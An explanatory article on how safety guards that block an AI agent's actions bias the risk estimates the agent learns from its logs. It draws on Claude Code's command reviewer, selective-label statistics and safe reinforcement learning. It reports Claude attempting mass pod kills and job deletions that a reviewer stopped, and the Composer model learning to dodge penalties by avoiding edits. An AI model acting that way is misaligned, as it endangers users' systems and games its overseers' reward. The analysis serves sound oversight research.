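# Survivorship bias in risk estimates that an agent learns from its own experience

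## What does an agent fail to learn when its dangerous actions are stopped?

Survivorship bias is the error of learning only from cases that passed a selection, as if they represented all cases. It can affect any agent, whether a person, an organisation or a computer program, that judges the danger of an action from its own experience. That experience includes the results of the actions the agent carried out, but not what would have happened if the actions that somebody stopped had gone ahead.

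One example comes from Claude Code, a programming tool in which Anthropic's AI model Claude writes and runs commands for a user. In one long session inside the company, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small units of running software on a shared computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. A separate program that reviews commands flagged these actions before they ran. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) lists this among three episodes that the program prevented, and reports that each time Claude either found a safer path or checked with the user.

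The log of such a session contains an alarming command, a refusal and then some harmless work. It contains no lost training jobs, because the command never ran. Anthropic also tested the reviewing program on 1,053 dangerous commands in a controlled test. The program stopped 937 of them, or 89 percent, while paid human testers who saw the same commands stopped 143. After a few months with a reviewer that good, an agent's records would show almost no damage. If the agent used them to estimate how often mass deletions do harm, it would find very little harm to count, and even less if the reviewer were better.

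### Agents, guards and logs

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, given everything it has seen and done so far. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on safety checks for agents built on language models, formally describes an agent as proposing an action at each step and receiving an observation after the action runs. An action that never runs therefore produces no observation.

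A guard is any person, rule or program that can stop a proposed action before it happens. A blocked action is one that a guard has stopped. A typical example is the guard in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers. It receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If the action is allowed, it runs and the environment moves to its next state. Otherwise the guard returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same state, up to a fixed number of retries.

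The action that finally runs may thus be the agent's second or third choice. It helps to distinguish the proposed action, which the agent chose, from the executed action, which took place and may be a replacement. A full log records the situation, the proposed action, the guard's verdict, the executed action and the outcome. Many real logs record less, and a log without the proposed actions gives no sign that the agent ever proposed anything dangerous.

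The harm rate of an action is the share of cases in which the action would cause harm if executed. It includes cases where the action was not executed, which is the main reason it is hard to estimate. The agent never sees the harm rate directly and has only a risk estimate, which is what it has learned about the rate so far. In some agents the estimate is a score or a written warning. Others rely on a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows a situation and an action. The system in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, generates a short video of the road ahead for each path a car might take, scores the videos for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the path with the best score. If the model cannot generate video of a crash, a dangerous path may score as well as a safe one.

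Agents now routinely learn from their own logs. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that work through a stream of tasks. After each task, a separate module turns the run into notes that the agent consults later. Some such methods filter the record further. Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable routines from web-browsing runs, keeps only the successful runs, and *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) objects that it cannot learn from failures or recoveries. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the record of past tasks to update the agent's guard and a set of written safety rules, but leaves the task-performing model unchanged. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes retraining the model itself. Composer, the coding model of the programming tool Cursor,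 learns from users' reactions to its work, and the team can ship a new version as often as every five hours.

### Selection

Survivorship bias is a form of selection bias, which distorts an estimate when the way cases are selected is related to what is being measured. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a way to estimate the vulnerability of each part of an aircraft from the damage on planes that had returned. Planes hit in the worst places had not come back, so a part with few holes among the survivors could be the part where a hit was most often fatal.

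For an agent with a guard the selection has a simple form. Let D be 1 if the guard lets an action through and 0 if it blocks the action, and let Y be 1 if harm follows and 0 if it does not. Then:

- if D = 1, Y is 0 or 1, and the log has it;
- if D = 0, nobody observes Y.

*Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) sets out this model for bail, where D is the judge's decision to release a defendant and Y is whether the defendant comes back to court. Such data have selective labels, meaning that the outcome is recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through. The harm rate is the probability that Y = 1 over all cases, including blocked ones, but the log gives the probability that Y = 1 among cases with D = 1. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on such data predicts how a case will turn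 out given that a human has already judged it favourably, rather than how any case will turn out.

The two probabilities differ because a working guard lets through safer cases than the ones it stops. They would be equal if the guard chose at random which cases to stop.

How much an agent can learn from its log depends on coverage, the condition that every action it has to judge has some chance of running and showing its result. A guard that stops a certain command nine times in ten still leaves a small sample of results, but one that stops it every time leaves none, and better statistics cannot replace the missing data. Chang and Wiens (2024) built a correction method for hospital data in which only some patients had received a laboratory test. They acknowledge in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that the method gives no information about patients who had no chance of being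 tested.

### Four ways an outcome goes missing

When a guard blocks an action, the log keeps the proposal and the refusal, and any outcome that comes next belongs to the replacement action. The refusal is only the guard's prediction that the action was dangerous, so a correct block and a false alarm look the same in the log. Guards also let some dangerous actions through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the reviewing program, reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent on 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude in employees' sessions and a miss rate of 17 percent on 52 dangerous ones from real sessions (a small sample, as the company acknowledges).

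An agent can also err by treating the missing outcome of a blocked command as zero damage. If its log records "no damage" for every blocked command, the entries are true, but they don't measure what the commands would have done. Chang and Wiens found the same mistake throughout medical machine learning, where data sets commonly count patients without a test result as not having the disease.

Filling the blank properly requires an outside label, which is a judgement or measurement of the blocked action's likely outcome from a source other than the agent's own experience. Cheng and colleagues' training scheme depends on such information. It penalises the guard heavily for passing a dangerous action and more lightly for flagging a harmless one, and the second penalty requires knowing that the action would have done no harm. In their experiments, the agent worked on two published safety benchmarks,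 and the system received official feedback after every task. Updating the written rules alone reduced the share of tasks with an unsafe outcome from 28.4 to 18.0 percent, but an agent working in a company has no benchmark to provide such feedback.

**The agent avoids the action.** Here the log has no entry, not even a refusal, so nobody can go back and label the missing case. Avoidance often follows from earlier bad experience. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, explains that a learner is unlikely to retry an option it underestimates. Avoidance can also come from the way people score the agent. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward. They report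 that editing rates would otherwise have fallen sharply.

**Someone steps in before the harm occurs.** Unlike in the first two cases, the action ran and the log records a safe outcome, so there is no blank to show that something is missing. Collisions are already rare in driving data, and *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* adds that they are rarer still because the drivers and safety operators who record the data resolve most conflicts before they escalate. The risky encounters that do appear in a driving log therefore nearly always end well. Unless the log also notes that someone braked hard or swerved, a model trained on it will learn to treat the risky approach as safe, even though the intervention prevented the harm.

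**The harm destroys both the agent and its record.** Examples are Wald's lost planes and a software agent whose command wipes the machine it runs on, including the log. Any agent that can still consult its own log will find no such event there, whatever the true harm rate. If copies of the agent run elsewhere, or an operator keeps records on another machine, the event may survive in their data, but no such outside record exists for a danger that threatens everyone at once.

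### The same gap in several fields

Researchers in different fields found this problem separately and gave it different names. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, note that a bank has no repayment record for the applicants it refused. Learning theorists call this one-sided feedback, because only one of the two possible decisions reveals the outcome. Jiang and colleagues trace the theory to Helmbold and others, who studied it as "apple tasting" (one learns about an apple by biting it) and proposed randomly turning some rejections into acceptances, less often over time. The term "selective labels" comes from work on bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their colleagues in 2017. The bail problem remains open, and Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, compared five ways of handling data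 on defendants whom Pennsylvania courts had refused bail. They warn that a system built on such data may reinforce a feedback loop, in which a model's estimates shape the data it learns from next.

In organisational research, Denrell and March (2001) argued in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that ordinary learning could explain why people and institutions often look averse to risk and resistant to change, which is usually attributed to their character or culture. Learners avoid options that went badly at first, so they stop getting information about them. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect. In the study of extinction risk, the missing cases are worlds where a catastrophe prevented human observers from existing, so no such catastrophe can appear in the history that human observers study. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the resulting blind spot the anthropic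 shadow.

### Two opposite errors

Missing outcomes can make a risk estimate too low or too high, and one agent may make both errors at once about different actions. It may mistake a dangerous action for a safe one. When the Wisconsin researchers gave two leading driving world models footage from the moments before real collisions, the models often generated a future without the crash. An agent may also keep treating a harmless action as dangerous. Jiang and colleagues show that a lending model that wrongly rejects a group of good borrowers can keep doing so indefinitely, even while it steadily receives new repayment data from everyone else.

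## How does blocking turn an accurate log into a wrong risk estimate?

Suppose an agent's log records 865 executed actions of one kind, 10 of which did harm. If the log is complete, the harm rate among those 865 actions is 1.16 percent. But the agent needs to know how often this kind of action would do harm if none were blocked, and the log covers only the actions that a guard allowed. The gap between the two rates depends on which actions the guard blocked and why.

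### Two probabilities

Write s for the situation and a for the proposed action. As before, D = 1 marks an action that the guard lets through and Y = 1 an action that does harm. For a blocked action, Y stands for what would have happened. The log yields

P(Y = 1 | s, a, D = 1),

the probability of harm among executed actions. The agent needs

P(Y = 1 | s, a),

the probability of harm among all proposed ones. Call the harm rate h and the log's figure p. Let b be the share of proposals that the guard blocks, and q the harm rate that the blocked actions would have had. Every proposal either runs or meets a block, so h is a weighted average:

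h = (1 − b) × p + b × q

Subtracting p from both sides gives the gap:

h − p = b × (q − p)

The log underestimates the risk of all attempted actions by the share that were blocked, multiplied by how much more often those actions would have caused harm than the rest. If a guard blocks one action in a hundred and is always right, the estimate is about one percentage point too low. That hardly matters if 20 percent of the other actions cause harm, but it matters a great deal if almost none of them do. If the blocked actions would have been safer on average than the rest, the log overestimates the risk.

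The log always supplies p, and it also supplies b if it records refusals. It contains no information about q, so more data of the same kind makes the estimate of p more precise but doesn't help estimate q.

The same error can be written in terms of the guard's own accuracy. Let r be the share of harmful actions that the guard catches and f the share of harmless ones that it stops by mistake. Out of all proposals, h × (1 − r) are harmful and get through, and (1 − h) × (1 − f) are harmless and get through. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of harm in the log, meaning the number of harmful actions for each harmless one:

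odds in the log = true odds × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent for Claude Code's reviewing program. At those rates, the odds of harm in the log are about 0.17 times the true odds, so an agent whose actions that program screens would underestimate the risk of a rare harm nearly sixfold.

### A thousand proposed actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 100 of which would do harm. The guard blocks 90 of the harmful actions and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. The other 10 harmful and 855 harmless actions run, so the log shows a harm rate of 1.16 percent (10 of 865), although the true rate among the proposed actions is 10 percent.

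The guard blocked 13.5 percent of the proposals, and two thirds of those were harmful, compared with 1.16 percent of the actions in the log. The formula for the gap therefore gives the same answer as before, 0.135 × (66.7 − 1.16), or 8.84 percentage points. The odds of a harmful action are 1 to 85.5 in the log, compared with true odds of 1 to 9.

An operator reads the log and sees that the guard has interrupted the agent 135 times, while the actions that ran seem to go wrong about once in 86 runs. The operator therefore removes the guard. Of the next thousand actions, 100 do harm, so the harm rate per executed action is 8.65 times what the operator expected from the log. Harms per thousand proposals rise tenfold, from 10 to 100, because the guard had been blocking nine in ten harmful actions.

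A longer log would have made the operator more confident. With a thousand times as many actions and the same proportions, a 95 percent confidence interval around the log's figure would run from 1.13 to 1.18 percent. The interval accounts for chance variation among the executed actions but not for how blocking determined which actions were executed.

A better guard would have made the case for removing it look even stronger. If it had blocked 99 of the 100 harmful actions, with the same 45 false alarms, the log would show one harm in 856 runs, or 0.12 percent, and understate the danger by a factor of about 86.

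### When the gap closes

Random blocking would not bias the risk estimate, but no useful guard blocks at random. A more realistic case is a guard whose decisions depend only on features the log records.

Suppose all 100 harmful actions are among 150 commands that name the production system, the live service that customers use. The guard blocks nine in ten of these 150 commands, picked at random, and nothing else. As before, it blocks 90 harmful and 45 harmless actions. But the log now contains 15 production commands that ran, and 10 of them did harm. If the agent looks at production commands separately, its estimate of their harm rate is two thirds, which matches the true rate of 100 in 150.

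The pooled figure of 1.16 percent is still too low, because production commands are underrepresented among the executed actions. The agent can correct for this with inverse probability weighting. Each production command had a one in ten chance of running, so the agent counts each of the 15 that ran as ten. The adjusted log has 100 harms in 1,000 actions, or 10 percent.

The correction rests on assumptions that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets out for automated decisions in courts, hospitals and social services. The first is unconfoundedness, which means that among cases with the same recorded features, whether the guard blocks an action is unrelated to whether the action would do harm. Coverage must also hold for every combination of recorded features. The third assumption is consistency, which means that the recorded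 outcome of a case is the outcome of the recorded decision. A common way of logging blocked actions violates consistency.

Unconfoundedness fails when the guard uses information that the log omits. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge or caseworker who considers a person's demeanour. A guard for a software agent might read the user's latest message while the log keeps only the command. Suppose that 300 commands name the production system, including all 100 harmful ones, and that the guard uses the user's messages to block 90 harmful and 45 harmless commands. Of the 165 production commands that ran, 10 (6.1 percent) caused harm, while the true rate for all 300 is 33.3 percent. Weighting raises the overall estimate only from 1.16 to 1.8 percent. The agent cannot tell from the log that the guard used more than the text of the command, so it has no sign that the correction failed.

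Coverage fails when the guard blocks every action of some kind. If it stopped all 150 production commands in the earlier example, the log would hold 850 harmless runs and no production command to count ten times. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that coverage is "rarely reasonable" to assume when people decide which outcomes become visible, because the cases they find easiest to refuse never enter the data. In New Hampshire, for instance, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no released murder defendants to learn from.

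A deterministic guard always gives the same verdict on the same input, which makes it hard for a log to both record everything the guard uses and include outcomes for every combination of features. If the log does record everything the guard uses, each combination either always runs or never runs, so the log is accurate for those that run and empty for the rest. If the same recorded combination sometimes runs and sometimes doesn't, the guard must have used something unrecorded, which is probably related to harm because the guard is meant to detect danger. The exception is when the difference comes from an accident unrelated to the danger, such as a reviewer being offline. Otherwise, someone has to deliberately let through a few randomly chosen actions that the guard would have stopped.

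A trained model will still estimate the risk of an action that never ran, but it does so by extrapolating from actions that did run, and the estimate may be poor. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this problem in a robot that learns to judge how close an action brings it to failure. The robot's training data came from a policy that sought only safety, and such a policy may never grasp a bag. The robot therefore had hardly any data on dragging the bag along the table, the sort of action it would have to judge in use.

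### What to record for a blocked action

An agent's designers also have to decide how to count blocked actions in the risk estimate. The running example has 135 blocked actions, and three simple rules for counting them give three different estimates.

- **Leave them out.** The estimate is 10 harms in 865 actions, or 1.16 percent.
- **Credit the proposed action with what the replacement did.** If a safe action replaced each of the 135, the log gains 135 harmless outcomes, and the estimate is 10 in 1,000, or 1.0 percent.
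- **Count every block as a harm.** The estimate is 145 in 1,000, or 14.5 percent.

The table shows how these estimates change with the quality of the guard. The true harm rate is 10 percent in every row, and the guard always blocks 45 harmless actions.

| Harmful actions blocked, of 100 | Blocked actions left out | Replacement's outcome credited | Every block counted as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 14.5% |
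| 90 | 1.16% | 1.0% | 14.5% |
| 99 | 0.12% | 0.1% | 14.5% |

Crediting the replacement gives the lowest figure because it spreads the same few harms over more actions. This figure equals the true harm rate multiplied by the share of harmful actions that the guard misses. Counting every block as a harm gives the total of harmful actions and false alarms, here 100 and 45. That total does not depend on how many harmful actions the guard catches, and it is never too low as long as the log records every harm that occurs. The true rate must therefore lie between 1.0 and 14.5 percent, a range that an agent can work out from the log alone.

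Counting every block as a harm can make the risk estimate too high. If all 45 false alarms concerned one harmless type of command, and the guard always blocked it, the agent would conclude that this command does harm every time. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes a more selective rule. It first predicts, from recorded features, how likely people are to let a case through. Where that chance is below a small threshold (5 percent in the experiments), it counts a refusal as a harm, and elsewhere it uses observed outcomes. This works if experts who always refuse a certain kind of case are right about it. The paper leaves to future work the possibility that they agree because they share a misconception.

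In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, training methods commonly credit an unsafe action with the reward for the action carried out instead. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared published methods that guarantee safety during training. In 17 of the general-purpose methods, a guard replaces or adjusts an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Five of these train the agent on the proposed action with the reward for the executed one. Six do the same but subtract a penalty when the guard steps in, and only two train on the executed action. The other four use a special scheme, do not learn under the guard or do not report what they do. The system in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also carries out a fallback when the proposed action is unsafe, but stores the proposed action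 in the agent's training data.

On-policy algorithms learn only from actions that the agent's current policy chose, and the policy did not choose the guard's replacement action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) therefore holds that these algorithms must store the proposed action. The paper acknowledges that the agent in effect learns in a world the guard keeps safe, and may perform badly without the guard. The record also breaks what Liu and colleagues call consistency, because it pairs the proposed action with the outcome of the replacement.

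*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a guard that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, for example by reducing a steering angle to the largest safe angle. Many unsafe actions then lead to the same replacement, the same next state and the same reward. The paper proves that an agent that learns accurately from such records gives every one of these unsafe actions exactly the value of the safe action that replaced it. An extremely dangerous action therefore gets the same value as one just over the limit. Better learning would not help, because the proof already assumes that the learner has fitted its data perfectly.

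*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this effect in a training run that had stalled. The guard mapped 55 percent of the range of possible actions onto a single action. The learned value varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run, so the agent could no longer distinguish between its options.

The usual remedy is a penalty, which often grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action. It teaches the agent to prefer actions that the guard would not change. Krasowski and colleagues found that adding a penalty improved training. But the designer chooses the penalty's size, so the resulting value is still not an estimate of how much harm the action would do.

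**Recording the executed action.** *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that an agent with such a guard learn from the executed action and not only from the proposed one. In the running example, this amounts to leaving out the blocked actions and logging each replacement under its own name. The record is then accurate, but it still contains no information about the blocked actions.

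In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to cross a shared space while a guard corrected any action that would lead to a collision, then switched the guard off. In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, robots trained with a standard algorithm that overvalues unsafe proposals collided in 98.3 percent of test runs, compared with 8.0 percent for robots trained only on executed actions. The groups used different learning algorithms, so the recording rule may not explain the whole difference.

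When Gadipudi and colleagues put 16 of the trained robots into one space, both groups collided in every run. The guard had kept crowded near-collisions out of the training data, so neither group had learned what to do in one. The researchers then trained the robots to imitate the guard's corrections in invented near-collisions. Collisions fell to zero for both algorithms with three robots, and to between 7 and 13 percent with 16. Recording the right action therefore isn't enough, because the data still lacks the situations that the guard prevented.

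Some designers might go further and discard every run in which a guard stepped in, on the grounds that the run is contaminated. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short LessWrong post, gives an example where this biases the estimate. An agent can take a safe route worth 1/2 or a risky route worth 1/3 on average (ignoring a discount that applies equally to both). The risky route can lead to a good state or a bad one. Whenever the agent reaches the bad state, a supervisor interrupts it, and the whole episode is removed from the data. The remaining episodes on the risky route all end well, so its estimated value doubles to 2/3 and the agent now prefers it. If the supervisor occasionally misses a bad state, a few bad episodes stay in the data, but the estimate is still biased unless it gives them extra weight.

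### The value of an overridden action

In the running example, each action is a single event with one outcome. Most reinforcement learning agents instead estimate an action's value, which is the total reward they expect from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. A guard can therefore distort the estimated values of both the action it overrides and the steps that led to it.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, provide a model for studying blocking. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a learning problem in terms of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor γ and the probability of each next state. They add a rule that gives the probability that each action is executed in a state, given the agent's policy. The rule can represent, for example, a guard that replaces dangerous actions. The resulting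 modified-action Markov decision process separates the action the agent would take from the action that is executed.

In this setting the agent sees which action ran, and it updates the value of that action only. An overridden action gets no update. The learning algorithms differ in how they value the step before. Q-learning moves its estimate for the executed action towards

reward + γ × value of the best action in the next state.

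A version of another algorithm, Sarsa, that uses executed actions moves its estimate towards

reward + γ × value of the action executed next.

Q-learning calculates values as if the agent's best action will run next, whatever the guard does. Langlois and Everitt prove that, under a condition on coverage, its estimates converge to the values actions would have without the guard. Sarsa with executed actions accounts for the guard's later interventions. If it converges, it gives each action the value it has when that action runs and the guard stays in place afterwards.

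*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gave an earlier example of how far these values can diverge. The agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, or move back and forth between two states and earn 1 at every step. Each future reward counts half as much as the one before, so staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. Then an operator begins to intervene in the second state, forcing the agent at least half the time to take an action that earns nothing. Q-learning still learns that moving is worth 2, while Sarsa learns that it is worth less than 1.75 and chooses to stay. The override makes Sarsa undervalue a good route, whereas a guard that prevents harm will make it overvalue a step towards danger, because the harm has never followed.

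The proof that Q-learning can estimate the world without the guard, while the guard is in place, requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. Agents normally meet this condition by occasionally choosing actions at random. Langlois and Everitt point out that random choice no longer guarantees this, because the rule that modifies actions operates after the agent has chosen. An action that the guard always blocks is never executed, so the proof doesn't cover its estimated value.

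Suppose an agent's only move from state A leads to state B. There it can ask the user, for a reward of 1, or delete the files, for a reward of −10. Either choice ends the task. The guard blocks every deletion and asks the user instead. All estimates start at 5, and γ is 0.9.

- The estimate for asking falls to 1, which is correct.
- The estimate for deleting stays at 5, because no deletion ever runs.
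- Q-learning uses the better of the two estimates in B, so it values the move from A at 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. The correct value is 0.9.
- Sarsa uses the action that ran, which was always asking, and values the move at 0.9.

Sarsa has the better estimate for the move, but both agents still rate deletion at 5 and asking at 1. Because deletion was blocked, its rating is still the number that a programmer entered before training. Both agents will therefore delete the files if the operator removes the guard. They would not do so if the estimates had started at 0.

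Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by making each interruption take effect with a probability below 1, which rises towards 1 slowly enough for every action to keep running now and then. In one schedule that satisfies their proof, the agent explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state and escapes an interruption with the same probability. If there are two actions, the one that both the agent and the operator avoid then runs with probability 1/(2n) on that visit. It runs about seven times on average over a million visits, and infinitely often over an unlimited future. If the chance of escaping an interruption fell as 1/n, the action would run about 1.3 times on average over all time, and the guarantee would be lost.

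So coverage is possible in principle with a guard that becomes almost perfectly reliable. But the stop button must sometimes fail, and each failure executes the action that the operator wanted to prevent. Seven trials might be acceptable for a robot that bumps into boxes, but even one would be unacceptable for a command that destroys a company's data.

### Is 1.16 percent really an error?

The log's figure is correct for actions that passed this guard. Of those, 1.16 percent did harm, and an operator who intends to keep the guard may not need to know what would happen without it. The 1.0 percent that comes from crediting replacements is also correct as a measure of how often a proposal leads to harm when the guard reviews it first. An insurer that covers the agent and the guard together would want that figure.

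The error is to use either figure as the action's harm rate. Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction for public institutions. A model trained on pooled records predicts outcomes under the mix of decisions people made in the past, so it can fail when those decisions change, whereas a model that predicts outcomes under a stated decision does not have this weakness. They cite work on "zombie predictions" in criminal justice, where risk scores based on pre-reform records overestimate the danger that defendants pose after the reform.

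The difference can reverse a choice between two actions. Suppose the agent can finish a task with either the action from the running example, which has a harm rate of 10 percent, or a second action, which has a harm rate of 2 percent and which the guard never blocks. The log shows harm rates of 1.16 percent for the first action and 2 percent for the second. With the guard in place, the agent is right to prefer the first, because only 1 percent of proposals to take it end in harm. On a machine without the guard, choosing the first action makes harm five times as likely as choosing the second.

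The harm rate among executed actions can also change even if the guard stays in place. If the agent's habits change and 200 of its next 1,000 proposals are harmful, the same guard, with the same accuracy, will let through 20 of them and 760 harmless ones. The harm rate among executed actions is then 2.6 percent, more than twice the rate in the old log.

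## When does missing experience make an agent too cautious?

An agent that avoids an action after a bad first result won't find out whether that result was bad luck. If the action happened to go well at first, the agent keeps using it and soon learns how risky it really is. The agent therefore corrects overestimates of danger less often than underestimates.

This asymmetry produces the hot stove effect that Denrell and March described. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, uses restaurants as an example. People return to a restaurant after a good first meal and so find out if it was a fluke, but they rarely return after a bad one.

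### One bad first try

Suppose an action does harm in 20 percent of cases, independently each time. An agent tries it once. If the first try does harm, the agent drops the action for good, and its estimate (the share of its tries that did harm) stays at 1. Otherwise it tries the action nine more times. On average 1.8 of those nine tries do harm, which gives an estimate of 0.18 over all ten. Across many such agents, the average final estimate is

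0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.344

instead of 0.2. If every agent made all ten tries, the unlucky fifth would end up with an average estimate of 0.28, and the overall average would be 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.18, or exactly 0.2. The whole error comes from the agents that stopped before nine more tries could bring their estimate down.

Giving the lucky agents more experience doesn't help. After 999 further tries they would know the true rate almost exactly, but the unlucky fifth would still believe that the action always does harm. The average estimate would rise slightly, to 0.36.

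The agents' combined record is accurate, unlike a guard's log, which underrepresents dangerous cases. Out of 100 agents, 20 make one try each and 80 make ten, so there are 820 tries and on average 164 harms, or 20 percent. An operator who pooled the agents' logs would estimate the risk correctly, but an agent that learns alone and stops after one bad try has only that try to learn from.

The overestimate matters only if the action is worth taking at its true harm rate but not at the estimated one. Stopping early makes many agents too cautious only if harm is common enough to occur in the first few tries. With a true harm rate of 1 percent, the average estimate is 1.9 percent, but the excess comes entirely from the one agent in a hundred whose first try did harm. About 90 in a hundred see no harm in ten tries and estimate the rate at zero.

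### Trying an action less often is enough

The bias can appear even if an agent still takes an action occasionally. Denrell gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of one university but hires a few from another when too few of its preferred candidates accept. The firm still learns about the second university, but more slowly.

His general theorem covers a learner that observes k payoffs, averages them, and then observes n more, where n is at least one and may depend on the first average. For any distribution of payoffs, the expected average of all the payoffs is below the true mean if n increases with the first average, and above it if n decreases.

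The proof is short. The first average counts towards the final one with weight

w = k / (k + n).

The later payoffs are right on average however many there are, so only the first average can introduce an error. The expected error equals the covariance between the first average and w, its weight in the overall average. A good start leads to more samples and so to a smaller w. The two therefore tend to move in opposite directions, which makes the covariance, and so the expected error, negative.

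To apply this to risk, replace payoff with harm. A bad start now means a high first average and few further tries, so the covariance is positive and the risk estimate is too high. In the example above, w is 1 after a harmful first try and 0.1 after a harmless one. The covariance works out at 0.144, which is the gap between 0.344 and 0.2. (The theorem assumes at least one further try, but the same calculation works with none.)

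Denrell also derives a formula for normally distributed payoffs with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The learner takes h more samples if its first average is above a cutoff c, and l more if it is not. The expected final average is

−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k / 2σ²).

In his example, the learner starts with two samples, then takes ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is negative. The true mean is 0. When the samples have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of learners end up with an average below the true mean. With a standard deviation of 5, the expected final average falls to −0.705.

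Suppose the payoffs are the hours of downtime an action causes, relative to the true average. An agent that samples this way overestimates the downtime by about 8 minutes if the downtime typically varies by an hour, and by about 42 minutes if it varies by five hours. If the first two tries each take an hour longer than the true average, the agent tries once more, and its final estimate is expected to be 40 minutes too high. If they each take an hour less, the agent tries ten more times, and its final estimate is expected to be only 10 minutes too low.

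The error grows with σ, so the more variable of two equally harmful actions will tend to look worse. An agent that only compares averages can therefore behave as if it disliked risk. Denrell and March predicted a similar bias against new actions, which may look worse at first than they really are, for instance because the agent hasn't practiced them yet.

### The error fades, but avoidance can last

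Denrell notes that the bias in the average disappears in the long run, because the average converges to the true mean as the number of samples grows. This requires the agent to keep trying the action, however rarely, because once the agent stops trying it, its estimate no longer changes.

An agent may also keep avoiding an action after its estimate of that action has become almost correct. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) analyses a common learning rule called ε-greedy. The agent usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. Over time ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops making random choices.

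Suppose one way of installing an update always causes an hour of downtime, while another is equally likely to cause none or two hours. Both average an hour of downtime. Haupt and Narayanan prove that in such a case the probability that the agent picks the predictable option approaches 1.

The agent keeps trying both options forever, so its estimates for both converge to one hour. But it chooses whichever estimate is lower, even by a tiny amount, and the variable option's estimate is slightly higher nearly all the time. While that estimate is higher, the agent tries the option only in occasional random picks, so the estimate hardly changes. If it becomes lower, the agent picks the option almost every time, and a run of bad luck soon raises the estimate again.

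The proof requires the preferred option to have a fixed outcome. When both options vary, the paper's simulations still show a preference for the less variable one, but not a complete one. The preference can persist for a while even when the variable option is better on average.

### Is the agent being irrational?

An agent is naive if it concludes from one harmful try that an action always does harm. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible harm rate before any evidence, and one harmful try moves its estimate only part of the way toward 100%.

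Denrell shows that this removes the bias on average. If the actions that different learners face come from the distribution in their prior, the average of their final beliefs equals the average of the prior, whatever rule they use to decide how much to sample. This is because a rational learner cannot expect new evidence to shift its belief in a particular direction. If it expected that, it should already have changed its belief.

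Yet most Bayesian learners can still end up pessimistic. Suppose harm rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent knows this. If its first try is harmful, its estimate rises to 2/3 and it stops. If the first try is harmless, its estimate falls to 1/3 and it tries nine more times. The average final estimate across agents is exactly 1/2, which matches the average harm rate. But 59 percent of agents end up with an estimate above 1/2, and only 36 percent with one below it. Most of the agents above 1/2 have an estimate of 2/3 based on a single try. The agents below 1/2 are fewer, but they have each made ten tries and their estimates can be further from 1/2, which balances the average.

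Denrell's own figures, which assume normal payoffs and the same sampling rule, are smaller. When the noise in a single payoff has the same variance as the prior, 53.4 percent of learners come to believe their option is worse than average, although only half of the options are. With five times as much noise, the share is 57.7 percent.

Each of these agents has used its evidence correctly, and a pessimistic one can tell that its estimate is based on very little evidence. It would be a mistake to read an estimate without its uncertainty, or to treat the agents' majority opinion as correct.

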